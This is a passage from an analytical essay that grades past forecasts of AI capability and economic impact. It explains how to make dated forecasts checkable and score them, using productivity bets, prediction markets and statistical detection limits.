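In September 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Machine learning experts had judged whether computers could do the tasks in 70 occupations, and Frey and Osborne used an algorithm to rate 702 occupations from those answers. They called the high-risk jobs "potentially automatable" over perhaps a "decade or two". That puts the deadline between September 2023 and September 2033, about 3,650 to 7,300 days after the estimate.

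The United States had 17 million more jobs ten years after Frey and Osborne's paper, as the BCG Henderson Institute points out, but this does not refute the paper, which did not forecast mass unemployment. Frey and Osborne stated in it that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and had not addressed pace. Yet about two years later Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The study is probably best read as giving a loose timeframe for when technology could automate jobs, and that timeframe has not fully elapsed.

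One of Osborne and Frey's own examples shows that the date when computers become able to do a job implies little about what will happen to the people who do it. The experts thought computers could not replace waiters, but the algorithm predicted that they could. Osborne and Frey wrote that the algorithm had been right, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

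*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares employment in 70 occupations in 2019 and 2024, which shows whether the jobs with the highest risk scores shrank. On average, employment fell 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. The number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of switchboard operators by 47%.

These averages count every occupation equally, regardless of its size. The number of fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation, rose 131%. Without that occupation, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6%, the same as in the moderate group. The scores therefore seem to give some indication of which jobs were vulnerable, but the evidence is weak because the period includes the pandemic and the sample covers only occupations for which today's AI is either unusually useful or of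 very little use.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The New Republic (2024) also quotes him as saying "It might be 10 years", which many retellings leave out. His deadlines were about November 2021 (roughly 1,830 days later) and November 2026 (roughly 3,650 days later).

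The number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals can't find enough of them, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

Hinton's prediction was about what AI could do, and in a narrow sense it came true early. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model, CheXNet, that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models answer a single question about one type of scan, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at another hospital. Whether AI "does better than radiologists" depends on whether that means detecting one disease in a test or reading the full range of scans that radiologists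 receive.

AI is even further from doing the whole job. Radiologists in one study of three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Law and insurance also slow adoption. US government health insurance pays for an image to be read only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

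Demand for radiologists' work grew. Their caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans faster and cheaper.

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023, seven years after making it, he gave AI another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which moved the deadline back twelve years, from 2021–2026 to 2033–2038. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

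Hinton was more candid in June 2026, when he called his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked talking to people and became a radiologist who only read scans. He still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans.

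The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction about diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training radiologists, which was not. Gans and his co-authors, who knew far less than Hinton about neural networks, later studied what radiologists do and concluded that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term.

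### Capability forecasts with known results

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to grade when many people answer the same precise questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on 172 questions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions that now have answers.

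Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

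An event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, so one such result proves little. Four in a row look worse, but they aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models led to all of them.

Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with a median forecast of 320,000.

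The 421 forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey were much more enthusiastic, and about half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Around the end of 2024, they predicted the values of several measures a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
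|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
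| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Progress matched or beat the forecast on four of the five tests. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology more than threefold. Their largest underestimate was of the companies' annualised revenue, which is what the companies would earn in a year at their current pace. The starting revenue figure was a few months out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even if the forecasters had known that and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only about $19 billion.

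Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, so it tracks adoption more closely than economic impact. Still, some of the most optimistic forecasters predicted only half the actual revenue, which counts against the view that usefulness always lags behind test scores.

### The first year of *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* made detailed predictions about 2025. Two of its co-authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimate in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that AI progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI fixes 85% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best model actually fixed 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast.

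In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from now on, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

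The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they are combined. They averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. With 84%, the first calculation would put superintelligence in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029.

One of the scenario's next tests looks hard to pass. At the scenario's pace, AI would by the end of 2026 have an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos could do tasks of about 4 hours at that success rate. To reach 120 hours by December, the task length would have to double about every six weeks, while recently it has doubled every four months.

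Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo therefore thought then that it was about as likely to be too slow as too fast, so it would be unfair to treat the forecast as bound to be too fast.

### Musk on intelligence and Amodei on code

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, some 630 days later. A forum post, *2025 in AI predictions*, rates a very similar statement by Musk as "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. By late 2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which almost no human can do, but the best AI agent matched professionals on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Musk didn't say what he meant by "smarter". He was clearly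 wrong if he meant better at everything, but if he meant better at hard reasoning problems, he has a case for some of them, though not all.

Dario Amodei's forecast about programming looks easier to check because it includes a number. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (roughly 90 to 180 days), and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months (365 days). The first deadline was June to September 2025, and the second was March 2026. This is a forecast about adoption, because it concerns how much code AI actually writes.

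Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of its customers. Broady and colleagues report that Spotify and other firms have since said that most of their developers only need to review code that AI has written. But Amodei had not limited his forecast to such firms, and nobody counts all the code that the world's programmers write, so there is no good basis for judging the forecast across the whole industry. It seems very unlikely, though, that AI was writing 90% of the industry's code by September 2025.

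It's also unclear what should count. A programmer who spends a morning working out what a payment system must do, and then has AI write 900 of its 1,000 lines, has met the 90% threshold whether AI saved an hour or a week. Even a precise count of lines would therefore be a poor measure of AI's effect on productivity or jobs.

### Does capability come early and impact late?

The simple lesson many people draw from this history is that AI becomes capable sooner than expected and the economy changes later than expected. The table groups the forecasts by the kind of event they dated.

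| Forecast | Days allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Simon, 1957: computer is chess champion | About 3,650 | About 30 years late |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work | About 7,300 | Over 40 years late |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of jobs automatable | About 3,650–7,300 | Later deadline still open |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists | About 1,830–3,650 | Early on some scans, late for the whole job |
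| Tournament, 2022: AI tests | Up to about three years | Earlier than expected |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | About 630 | Late on most readings |
| AI Digest survey: five tests | About 365 | Mostly on time or early |
| *AI 2027*: software repairs | About 90 | Late |
| **Adoption** | | |
| AI Digest survey: AI companies' revenue | About 365 | Nearly twice the forecast |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | About 90–180 | True at some firms, unknown overall |
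| **Impact** | | |
| Simon: family income after 2000 | About 12,500 | Less than half the forecast |

Whether AI has progressed faster or slower than forecast depends on whose forecasts we choose, because forecasts vary far more than progress does. AI progressed faster than superforecasters expected, about as fast as the survey's enthusiasts expected, and more slowly than Musk or *AI 2027* described. Early AI researchers were wrong by decades.

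The second half has some support. Radiologists kept their jobs, and both Altman and Amodei have softened their claims about office work. But revenue, the only commercial measure in the survey, grew much faster than expected. People may start paying for AI sooner than forecasters expect and reorganise their work later, which would fit what happened with electric motors. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the cases in the table are too few and too varied to establish it.

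### The forecasts people remember

People remember forecasts that were bold, came from someone famous or failed badly. A professor who said in 1960 that thinking machines might take a century would have attracted little attention. Muehlhauser suspects that the sceptics among early AI researchers had less reason to write their views down.

In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Most of the field was much less optimistic than Simon had been. A decade of disappointments may explain part of the difference, but anyone who judges the field by its most quoted members will overestimate how wrong experts were.

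Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had serious errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

Selection can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* became well known because so much of it came true, while many less accurate essays from that year are forgotten. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, lists the 2021 essay's misses: AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025 as predicted, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. These misses fit the pattern of capabilities arriving earlier than forecast and effects arriving later, but they come from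 an essay that is remembered for its accuracy.

Collecting more forecasts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Muehlhauser examined a set of 65 published predictions of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The set's compilers had links to the last two groups.

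Any list of expired forecasts of economic change will also contain too many with short deadlines, which makes it look as though forecasters generally expect change too soon. If one economist said in 2016 that AI would transform the economy within ten years, and another said within forty, only the first forecast has expired, so only the first can count as a failure. The bias is weaker for forecasts that something *won't* happen by a given date, because the event can happen before the deadline and refute them, as the Olympiad result did.

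The tournament and the AI Digest survey avoid most of these problems, because the organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers and then graded every question that came due. The tournament also compared its participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The people who did best on short-term questions didn't share a particular view of long-term risks, so a good record over three years is weak evidence of who is right about the next nineteen years.

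Neither sample yet has results for forecasts of AI's effect on growth, productivity or employment, so the claim that economic effects arrive late rests mostly on cases people remember, such as Hinton's. Better evidence should come around 2030, when the tournament's questions on labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of US GDP are due to be resolved. A bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon on productivity growth in the 2020s is due to be settled shortly before then.

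## How can a dated forecast be made checkable?

Brynjolfsson and Gordon made their bet in a San Diego bar in 2020, according to Philenews' *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*. Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity in US businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise Gordon wins. The $400 stake goes to charity. The threshold looked high at the time because productivity had grown only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, as *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* points out.

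Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, and with thirteen quarters left it needs to grow only about 1.0% a year to keep the average above 1.8%. Even the slow pace of the 2010s would be just enough. Yet in August 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, gave Brynjolfsson only a 66% chance in *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks low, but only 14 people had answered. The Tribune has since reported that the government revised second-quarter growth up from 1.4% to 2.1%.

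The bet doesn't mention AI, so a win for Brynjolfsson wouldn't show what AI contributed. Daniel Rock, who worked with Brynjolfsson on the productivity J-curve, expects him to win but thinks generative AI is still too new to show up in national figures. Rock suspects that the machine learning of the 2010s is responsible for the productivity growth.

### What the terms have to settle

A forecast is checkable if two people who otherwise disagree would agree, at the deadline, on whether it came true. It needs resolution criteria (a variable, a threshold, a data source and a deadline) and a rule for handling revised data. It also needs a probability, so that readers can tell how confident the forecaster was.

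A newer bet has more detailed terms. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive growth in the United States, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. The table compares the one-sentence wager between Brynjolfsson and Gordon with the rules in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

| | Brynjolfsson and Gordon | MacAskill and Moll |
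|---|---|---|
| Variable | US output per hour, businesses outside farming | US real GDP per person |
| Threshold | Average growth above 1.8% a year | 15% above the highest level reached at least a year earlier |
| Data source | Not in the sentence | A named series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Revisions | Not in the sentence | First release counts, or the third estimate if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5% |
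| Deadline | Fourth quarter of 2029 | Fourth quarter of 2033, about 2,600 days from now |
| Stakes | Equal | Four to one, which implies 20% |

MacAskill and Moll compare output with its previous peak so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown almost 18% in that year, but people would be no richer on average than before the recession. They also count only humans in the population, in case official statistics start to include AI systems.

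Such details could decide the bet. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows 15.4% in the year to the start of 2030. If the population grew 0.5% that year, output per person would grow 14.8%, and both sides would have to wait for the third estimate to know who had won.

The rule on revisions matters most for short periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Two months later the figure was 1.8%, according to Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Frey's preferred measure, which leaves out the effect of running people and machines harder, grew 0.2% over the year. A forecast of "productivity growth above 2% in late 2025" could therefore have been right or wrong, depending on the measure and on when somebody checked.

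Annual figures are also revised. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) put US productivity growth for 2024 at 2.7%, but the official figure is now 3.2%, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports Brynjolfsson's February estimate of about 2.7% for 2025, but the official figure is now 2.3%. A half-point change in one year moves a ten-year average by only 0.05 points, so revisions are unlikely to decide Brynjolfsson's bet unless it is very close.

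A bet's stakes only set a bound on the probability each bettor has in mind. Brynjolfsson and Gordon registered their bet on the website Long Bets, which requires equal stakes (Gwern, *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*), so we can infer only that each man thought himself more likely to be right than wrong. MacAskill's odds imply that he gives explosive growth by 2033 at least a 20% chance and that Moll gives it less, but MacAskill might think 25% or 70%. Moll's real figure is probably far below 20%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), he and Alex Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable expectation.

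### Thresholds that misfire

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered a bet to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. DeBoer would win if the US economy was still "normal" on 14 February 2029, about 800 days from now, meaning that all 17 of his conditions held. Most of the conditions allow a very wide range. Unemployment of 18% counts as normal, as does real GDP anywhere from 30% below to 35% above its level at the time of the offer. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a play-money prediction market, gave deBoer a 60% chance.

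The outcome could depend on one loosely worded condition. DeBoer requires that no "occupational category" lose half its jobs. If a category is a broad group, such as all office and administrative work, a loss that large would be a catastrophe. If it is one of the 830 detailed occupations the government tracks, a single shrinking trade would violate the condition. Telemarketing lost about half its jobs between 2019 and 2024, and nobody called the economy abnormal because of it. In April, traders gave this condition a 71% chance, the lowest on a companion page, *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

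In *AI and the Economy*, Kling spotted the same flaw and also gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, though he expects many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years. DeBoer replied that it was hard to choose thresholds that only AI would breach, since unemployment had reached 15% a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. That difficulty is real, but wide limits create another problem, because deBoer could still win if the economy were in a depression, with 15% unemployment and a fifth less output.

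Official statistics can also miss the event a forecaster has in mind. The economist Bryan Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky runs to the end of 2044, about 6,600 days from now. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level, and otherwise pays Caplan $1,000. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that they will judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so factories run by AI in space would count even if statisticians left them out. This flexibility requires a judge, and the judge is Caplan himself. That works between two people who trust each other, but a public forecast needs a judge with no stake in the answer.

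### Two loose claims rewritten

Someone who has made a careful bet can still make a loose forecast. According to Philenews, Gordon now expects AI to transform or eliminate about a third of US white-collar jobs within five years. A job might count as transformed if the people doing it use one new program, so the forecast could come true in a weak sense very soon.

Mostaque's thousand-day forecast is harder to check because it ends in a point of no return, which nobody can observe directly. In December 2028 he could still claim that the change had become irreversible and would show later, and no statistic could prove him wrong. One could instead check whether the alternatives have disappeared. For the plan examiners in the first section, alternatives disappeared on the day the last colleges closed their courses, which anyone could have dated, but no single event would mark that point for a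 whole economy.

The other way to make a forecast checkable is to date its consequences. *The Thousand-Day Window* predicts that, by default, most people will have enough to survive but "not enough to matter". For that to happen, labour's share of output would have to fall a long way and stay low. Altman's claim still needs a definition of superintelligence and a range of dates with a probability for each. The table gives a possible version of both forecasts. Its thresholds and probabilities are only illustrations, and each forecaster would have to choose his own.

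| | Mostaque | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Labour share, US businesses outside farming (now 53.0%) | Research contests between AI and the best available human teams |
| Threshold | Below 48% for eight quarters in a row | AI wins at least 90 out of 100 |
| Data source | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Specialists who judge the results without knowing who produced them |
| Revisions | First estimate for each quarter counts | Verdicts are final |
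| Deadline | The eight quarters begin by the end of 2030 | 16 March 2030, 10 December 2032 and 2 June 2038 |
| Probability | 80% | 10%, 50% and 80% |

A fall to 48% would be somewhat larger than the one in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario. The deadline is two years after the end of Mostaque's range because consequences take time to appear. For the same reason, the new version can't distinguish a turning point after 800 days from one after 1,200, so it loses most of the precision in his claim. Eight quarters are also too few to show that a change is "irreversible", since the labour share could recover in the 2040s. And power could pass permanently to a few companies while wages stayed high for another ten years, in which case the forecast would fail even though Mostaque was right.

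Altman's version loses less by being made checkable. The contests would take place 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 days after his essay, and would need a limit on computing costs and a set of problems that neither side had seen. They would cover only work that human specialists can judge, but without some such definition, Altman and a sceptic could disagree for decades about whether superintelligence had arrived.

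### Scoring the probabilities

The simplest scoring rule for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is

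q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% but announces 95% to get attention raises the expected score from 0.21 to about 0.27.

For a forecast spread over many dates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline: "by day 1", "by day 2" and so on. Written out, it is

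the sum over all days t of (F(t) − H(t))²

where F(t) is the forecast probability that the event happens by day t, and H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The result is in days. Suppose Ana gives a 25% chance to day 1,000, 50% to day 2,000 and 25% to day 3,000, while Ben is certain of day 2,000.

| Event happens on | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2,000 | 125 days | 0 days |
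| Day 3,000 | 625 days | 1,000 days |
| Day 5,000 | 2,625 days | 3,000 days |

In the second row, for example, Ana's F(t) is 0.25 for 1,000 days and 0.75 for the next 1,000, when it should have been 0 throughout, so her score is 1,000 × 0.0625 + 1,000 × 0.5625. Ben's score is the number of days by which he was wrong. Ana's caution makes her score slightly worse than Ben's when he is right or nearly right, and better when he is wrong by more than 250 days.

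An event that never happens would give both Ana and Ben an infinite score, so forecasters need to agree on a last day. If they stop counting at day 7,000 and the event hasn't happened, Ana scores 4,625 and Ben 5,000. No scoring rule can identify the better forecaster from one event, because luck affects the result too much.

### When nothing happens

A forecast can lose credibility before its deadline if nothing happens. Suppose the event has the same chance of happening every day. If the median is m days, the probability of no event by day t is

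2^(−t/m)

The table compares a forecast with a median of 1,000 days and one with a median of 7,000. The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it was under the longer forecast that the transformation would not have happened by that day. Days are counted from the publication of Mostaque's book, so day 471 is 6 December 2026.

| Days without the event | Probability if the median is 1,000 | Probability if the median is 7,000 | Ratio |
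|---|---|---|---|
| 471 | 72% | 95% | 1.3 |
| 1,200 | 44% | 89% | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 13% | 74% | 6 |
| 5,000 | 3% | 61% | 20 |

Someone who first found the two forecasts equally believable would now give the longer one a probability of 57%, a very small change after more than fifteen months. By day 3,000, in November 2033, that probability would be 86%.

Narrow forecasts can be tested much sooner than vague ones. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 95% chance of happening by day 1,200, and it doesn't happen. That forecaster gave this outcome a 5% chance, while the forecaster with the median of 7,000 days gave it 89%, about 18 times as much. A vague short forecast would take almost 5,000 days to reach that ratio. If Mostaque was that confident in "800 to 1,200" days, and if everyone could see whether his turning point had come, December 2028 would be a real test of his forecast.

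These ratios depend on the daily chance being constant. *AI 2027* put almost all of its dramatic events in the third year, so a quiet first year was no evidence against it. Gradual change is also evidence. Two quiet years in which AI's share of office work rose from 1% to 15% would count against a forecast much less than two in which it stayed at 1%.

### Conditions and milestones

Forecasts of AI capability often need to be linked explicitly to forecasts of economic impact. If Altman gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by December 2032, and gave economic growth above 10% a 40% chance within five years of its arrival, the implied chance of both would be 20%. A critic could then say which of the two estimates was wrong.

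Metaculus has such a question about the world economy, *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024). In 2025, when only 32 people had answered, the median answer was growth of 9.4% a year, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.9% to 23.3%. That median is much higher than the economists' 3.5% for the late 2040s after rapid progress, though the two questions define the AI differently. The Metaculus question is due to close at the start of 2036, so it can be graded on schedule only if AGI arrives by about the end of 2030.

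A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and it doesn't have to describe cause and effect. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026), the median forecast is that US employment in 2035 will be 2.2% below its 2025 level, or 0.7% above it if AI stops improving on benchmarks. The gap of about three points may not be the effect of further AI progress alone, because forecasters may have considered that a world in which progress stops might also have had a financial crash or a war over chip factories.

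When a forecast's deadline is years away, milestones can provide earlier evidence. Suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance that half of US workers will use AI daily by 2030, and a sceptic gives 40%. The result would favour the optimist by two to one if this happens, and the sceptic by three to one (60% against 20%) if it doesn't. Even an impressive milestone wouldn't help decide between them if both gave it a 90% chance.

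Good milestones for growth itself may be hard to find. In *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, Bloom (2026) contrasts a self-reinforcing boom with a future in which bottlenecks limit growth, and judges the two "difficult to distinguish" for many years. Data on adoption, prices and the use of AI in research could show which is happening sooner than GDP could.

### Forecasts that change behaviour, and deadlines that move

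Mostaque wants people to prevent the future he describes. If they heed his warning and succeed, his forecast will turn out wrong. A forecaster who hopes to be proved wrong in this way should give separate probabilities for what happens with and without the preventive policy. For example, the forecaster could give the predicted outcome an 80% chance if no large country taxes AI companies heavily by 2028, and a 30% chance if one does. Otherwise the forecaster can explain away any failure by saying that people heeded the warning.

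The same thing can happen without any policy. Metaculus notes that students already doubt whether degrees in fields that AI might automate will lead to jobs, and the median forecast is that US humanities degrees will fall 13% by 2034–35. If enough students avoid a subject, the few who graduate in it may find work easily. A forecast of high unemployment among them would then be wrong partly because students acted on it. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, since investors who expect a boom pay for the data centres that a boom would need.

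A forecast can be consistent even if its date slips by a full day every day, though this looks suspicious. Someone who thinks the transformation has a constant chance of happening each day, with a median wait of 1,000 days, will still give a median of 1,000 more days after 471 days without it. But the original forecast gave only a one-in-eight chance of 3,000 days passing without the transformation, and others can hold the forecaster to that probability.

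The fairest way to score a revised forecast is to weight each version by how long it stood. Suppose someone gives an event a 90% chance for 1,000 days, cuts this to 10% for the last 100, and the event doesn't happen. The average Brier score is (1,000 × 0.81 + 100 × 0.01) ÷ 1,100, or 0.74. The late correction improves the score only slightly, from 0.81, because the first 1,000 days still count.

### Live questions on growth and jobs

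The Metaculus hub has checkable questions about the US economy in 2030 and 2035. The table shows the medians on 5 December 2026, with the middle half of each forecast in brackets.

| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, compared with 2025 | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) |
| Software developers, compared with 2025 | −6.7% (−21.9 to +5.3) | −10.4% (−31.8 to +4.9) |
| Labour productivity, compared with 2025 | +15.4% (+8.4 to +26.1) | +27.5% (+17.5 to +40.2) |
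| Labour share of national income | 57.8% (53.4 to 60.7) | 55.7% (51.0 to 60.3) |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 9.5% (7.1 to 11.7) | 10.5% (7.9 to 13.6) |
| Workers who use AI daily | 52% (38 to 65) | 67% (50 to 79) |

Only 31 to 62 people answered each of these questions. Their median forecast amounts to productivity growth of 2.9% a year until 2030, which would be the fastest sustained growth since the computer boom, and then about 2.0% a year until 2035. The drop may reflect disagreement between the different people who answered the two questions, since it would be strange for AI's effect to fade just as AI became more capable. The labour share here is a fraction of national income, so it isn't comparable with the 53.0% for businesses outside farming.

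Other markets imply a greater risk of job losses. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reported in June that traders on Kalshi, where people bet real money, saw a 75% chance of US unemployment above 7% in 2030 and a 45% chance of a recession in 2027. If the labour force stayed the same size, 7% unemployment would mean about 3% fewer jobs than today. On Metaculus, a fall of that size lies between the median and the lower quartile, so it is less likely than not. Part of the gap could come from how the questions are worded, since unemployment is much more likely to exceed 7% for a single month than for a whole year.

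The odds in MacAskill's bet are the clearest available estimate of the chance of a growth boom by 2033, though five people set them rather than a market. An older Manifold question, *Will US Real GDP accelerate dramatically over 2023-2026?*, will resolve sooner. In April 2026 traders gave a 4% chance that real GDP in the fourth quarter of 2026 would be at least 21.55% higher than four years earlier, which requires growth of 5% a year.

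## What do the economic statistics show so far, and how much can they show?

Even a well-worded forecast of faster productivity growth can take decades to check, because the figures vary so much from quarter to quarter. Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% two quarters later. The economists Kahn and Rich found in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that the rate had been above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947. A change in the underlying trend therefore takes many quarters to detect, unless it is very large.

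### How many quarters it takes

The "noise" is the standard deviation of quarterly growth around its trend, and averaging n quarters divides it by the square root of n. An analyst who wants false alarms only 5% of the time should announce a change only if average growth exceeds the old trend by 1.645 times this smaller figure. To have an 80% chance of catching a real change, the change must exceed that threshold by a further 0.842 times. Therefore

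shift = (1.645 + 0.842) × noise ÷ √n

and, rearranged,

quarters needed ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (noise ÷ shift)²

The table assumes that quarters are independent, that the analyst knows the old trend exactly, and that the whole shift happens at once.

| Rise in yearly growth | Noise of 2.5 points | Noise of 2.9 points | Noise of 3.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 79 quarters (7,200 days) | 106 quarters (9,700 days) | 192 quarters (17,500 days) |
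| 2 points | 10 quarters (900 days) | 13 quarters (1,200 days) | 24 quarters (2,200 days) |
| 8 points | 1 quarter | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |

Growth since 2019 has been 0.7 percentage points higher than in 2007–2019. A rise of two points would be a bigger acceleration than the one during the computer boom of the 1990s, and a rise of eight points would bring growth close to the double digits that Elon Musk predicts.

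Noise of 2.5 points is realistic for recent decades, though slightly low. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) gives 2.4 points for the first estimates of growth in 2000–2015 and 2.9 points for estimates of the same quarters made five years later. The later estimates are more accurate but also more volatile. The highest value in the table comes from *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) and covers the whole period since the Second World War.

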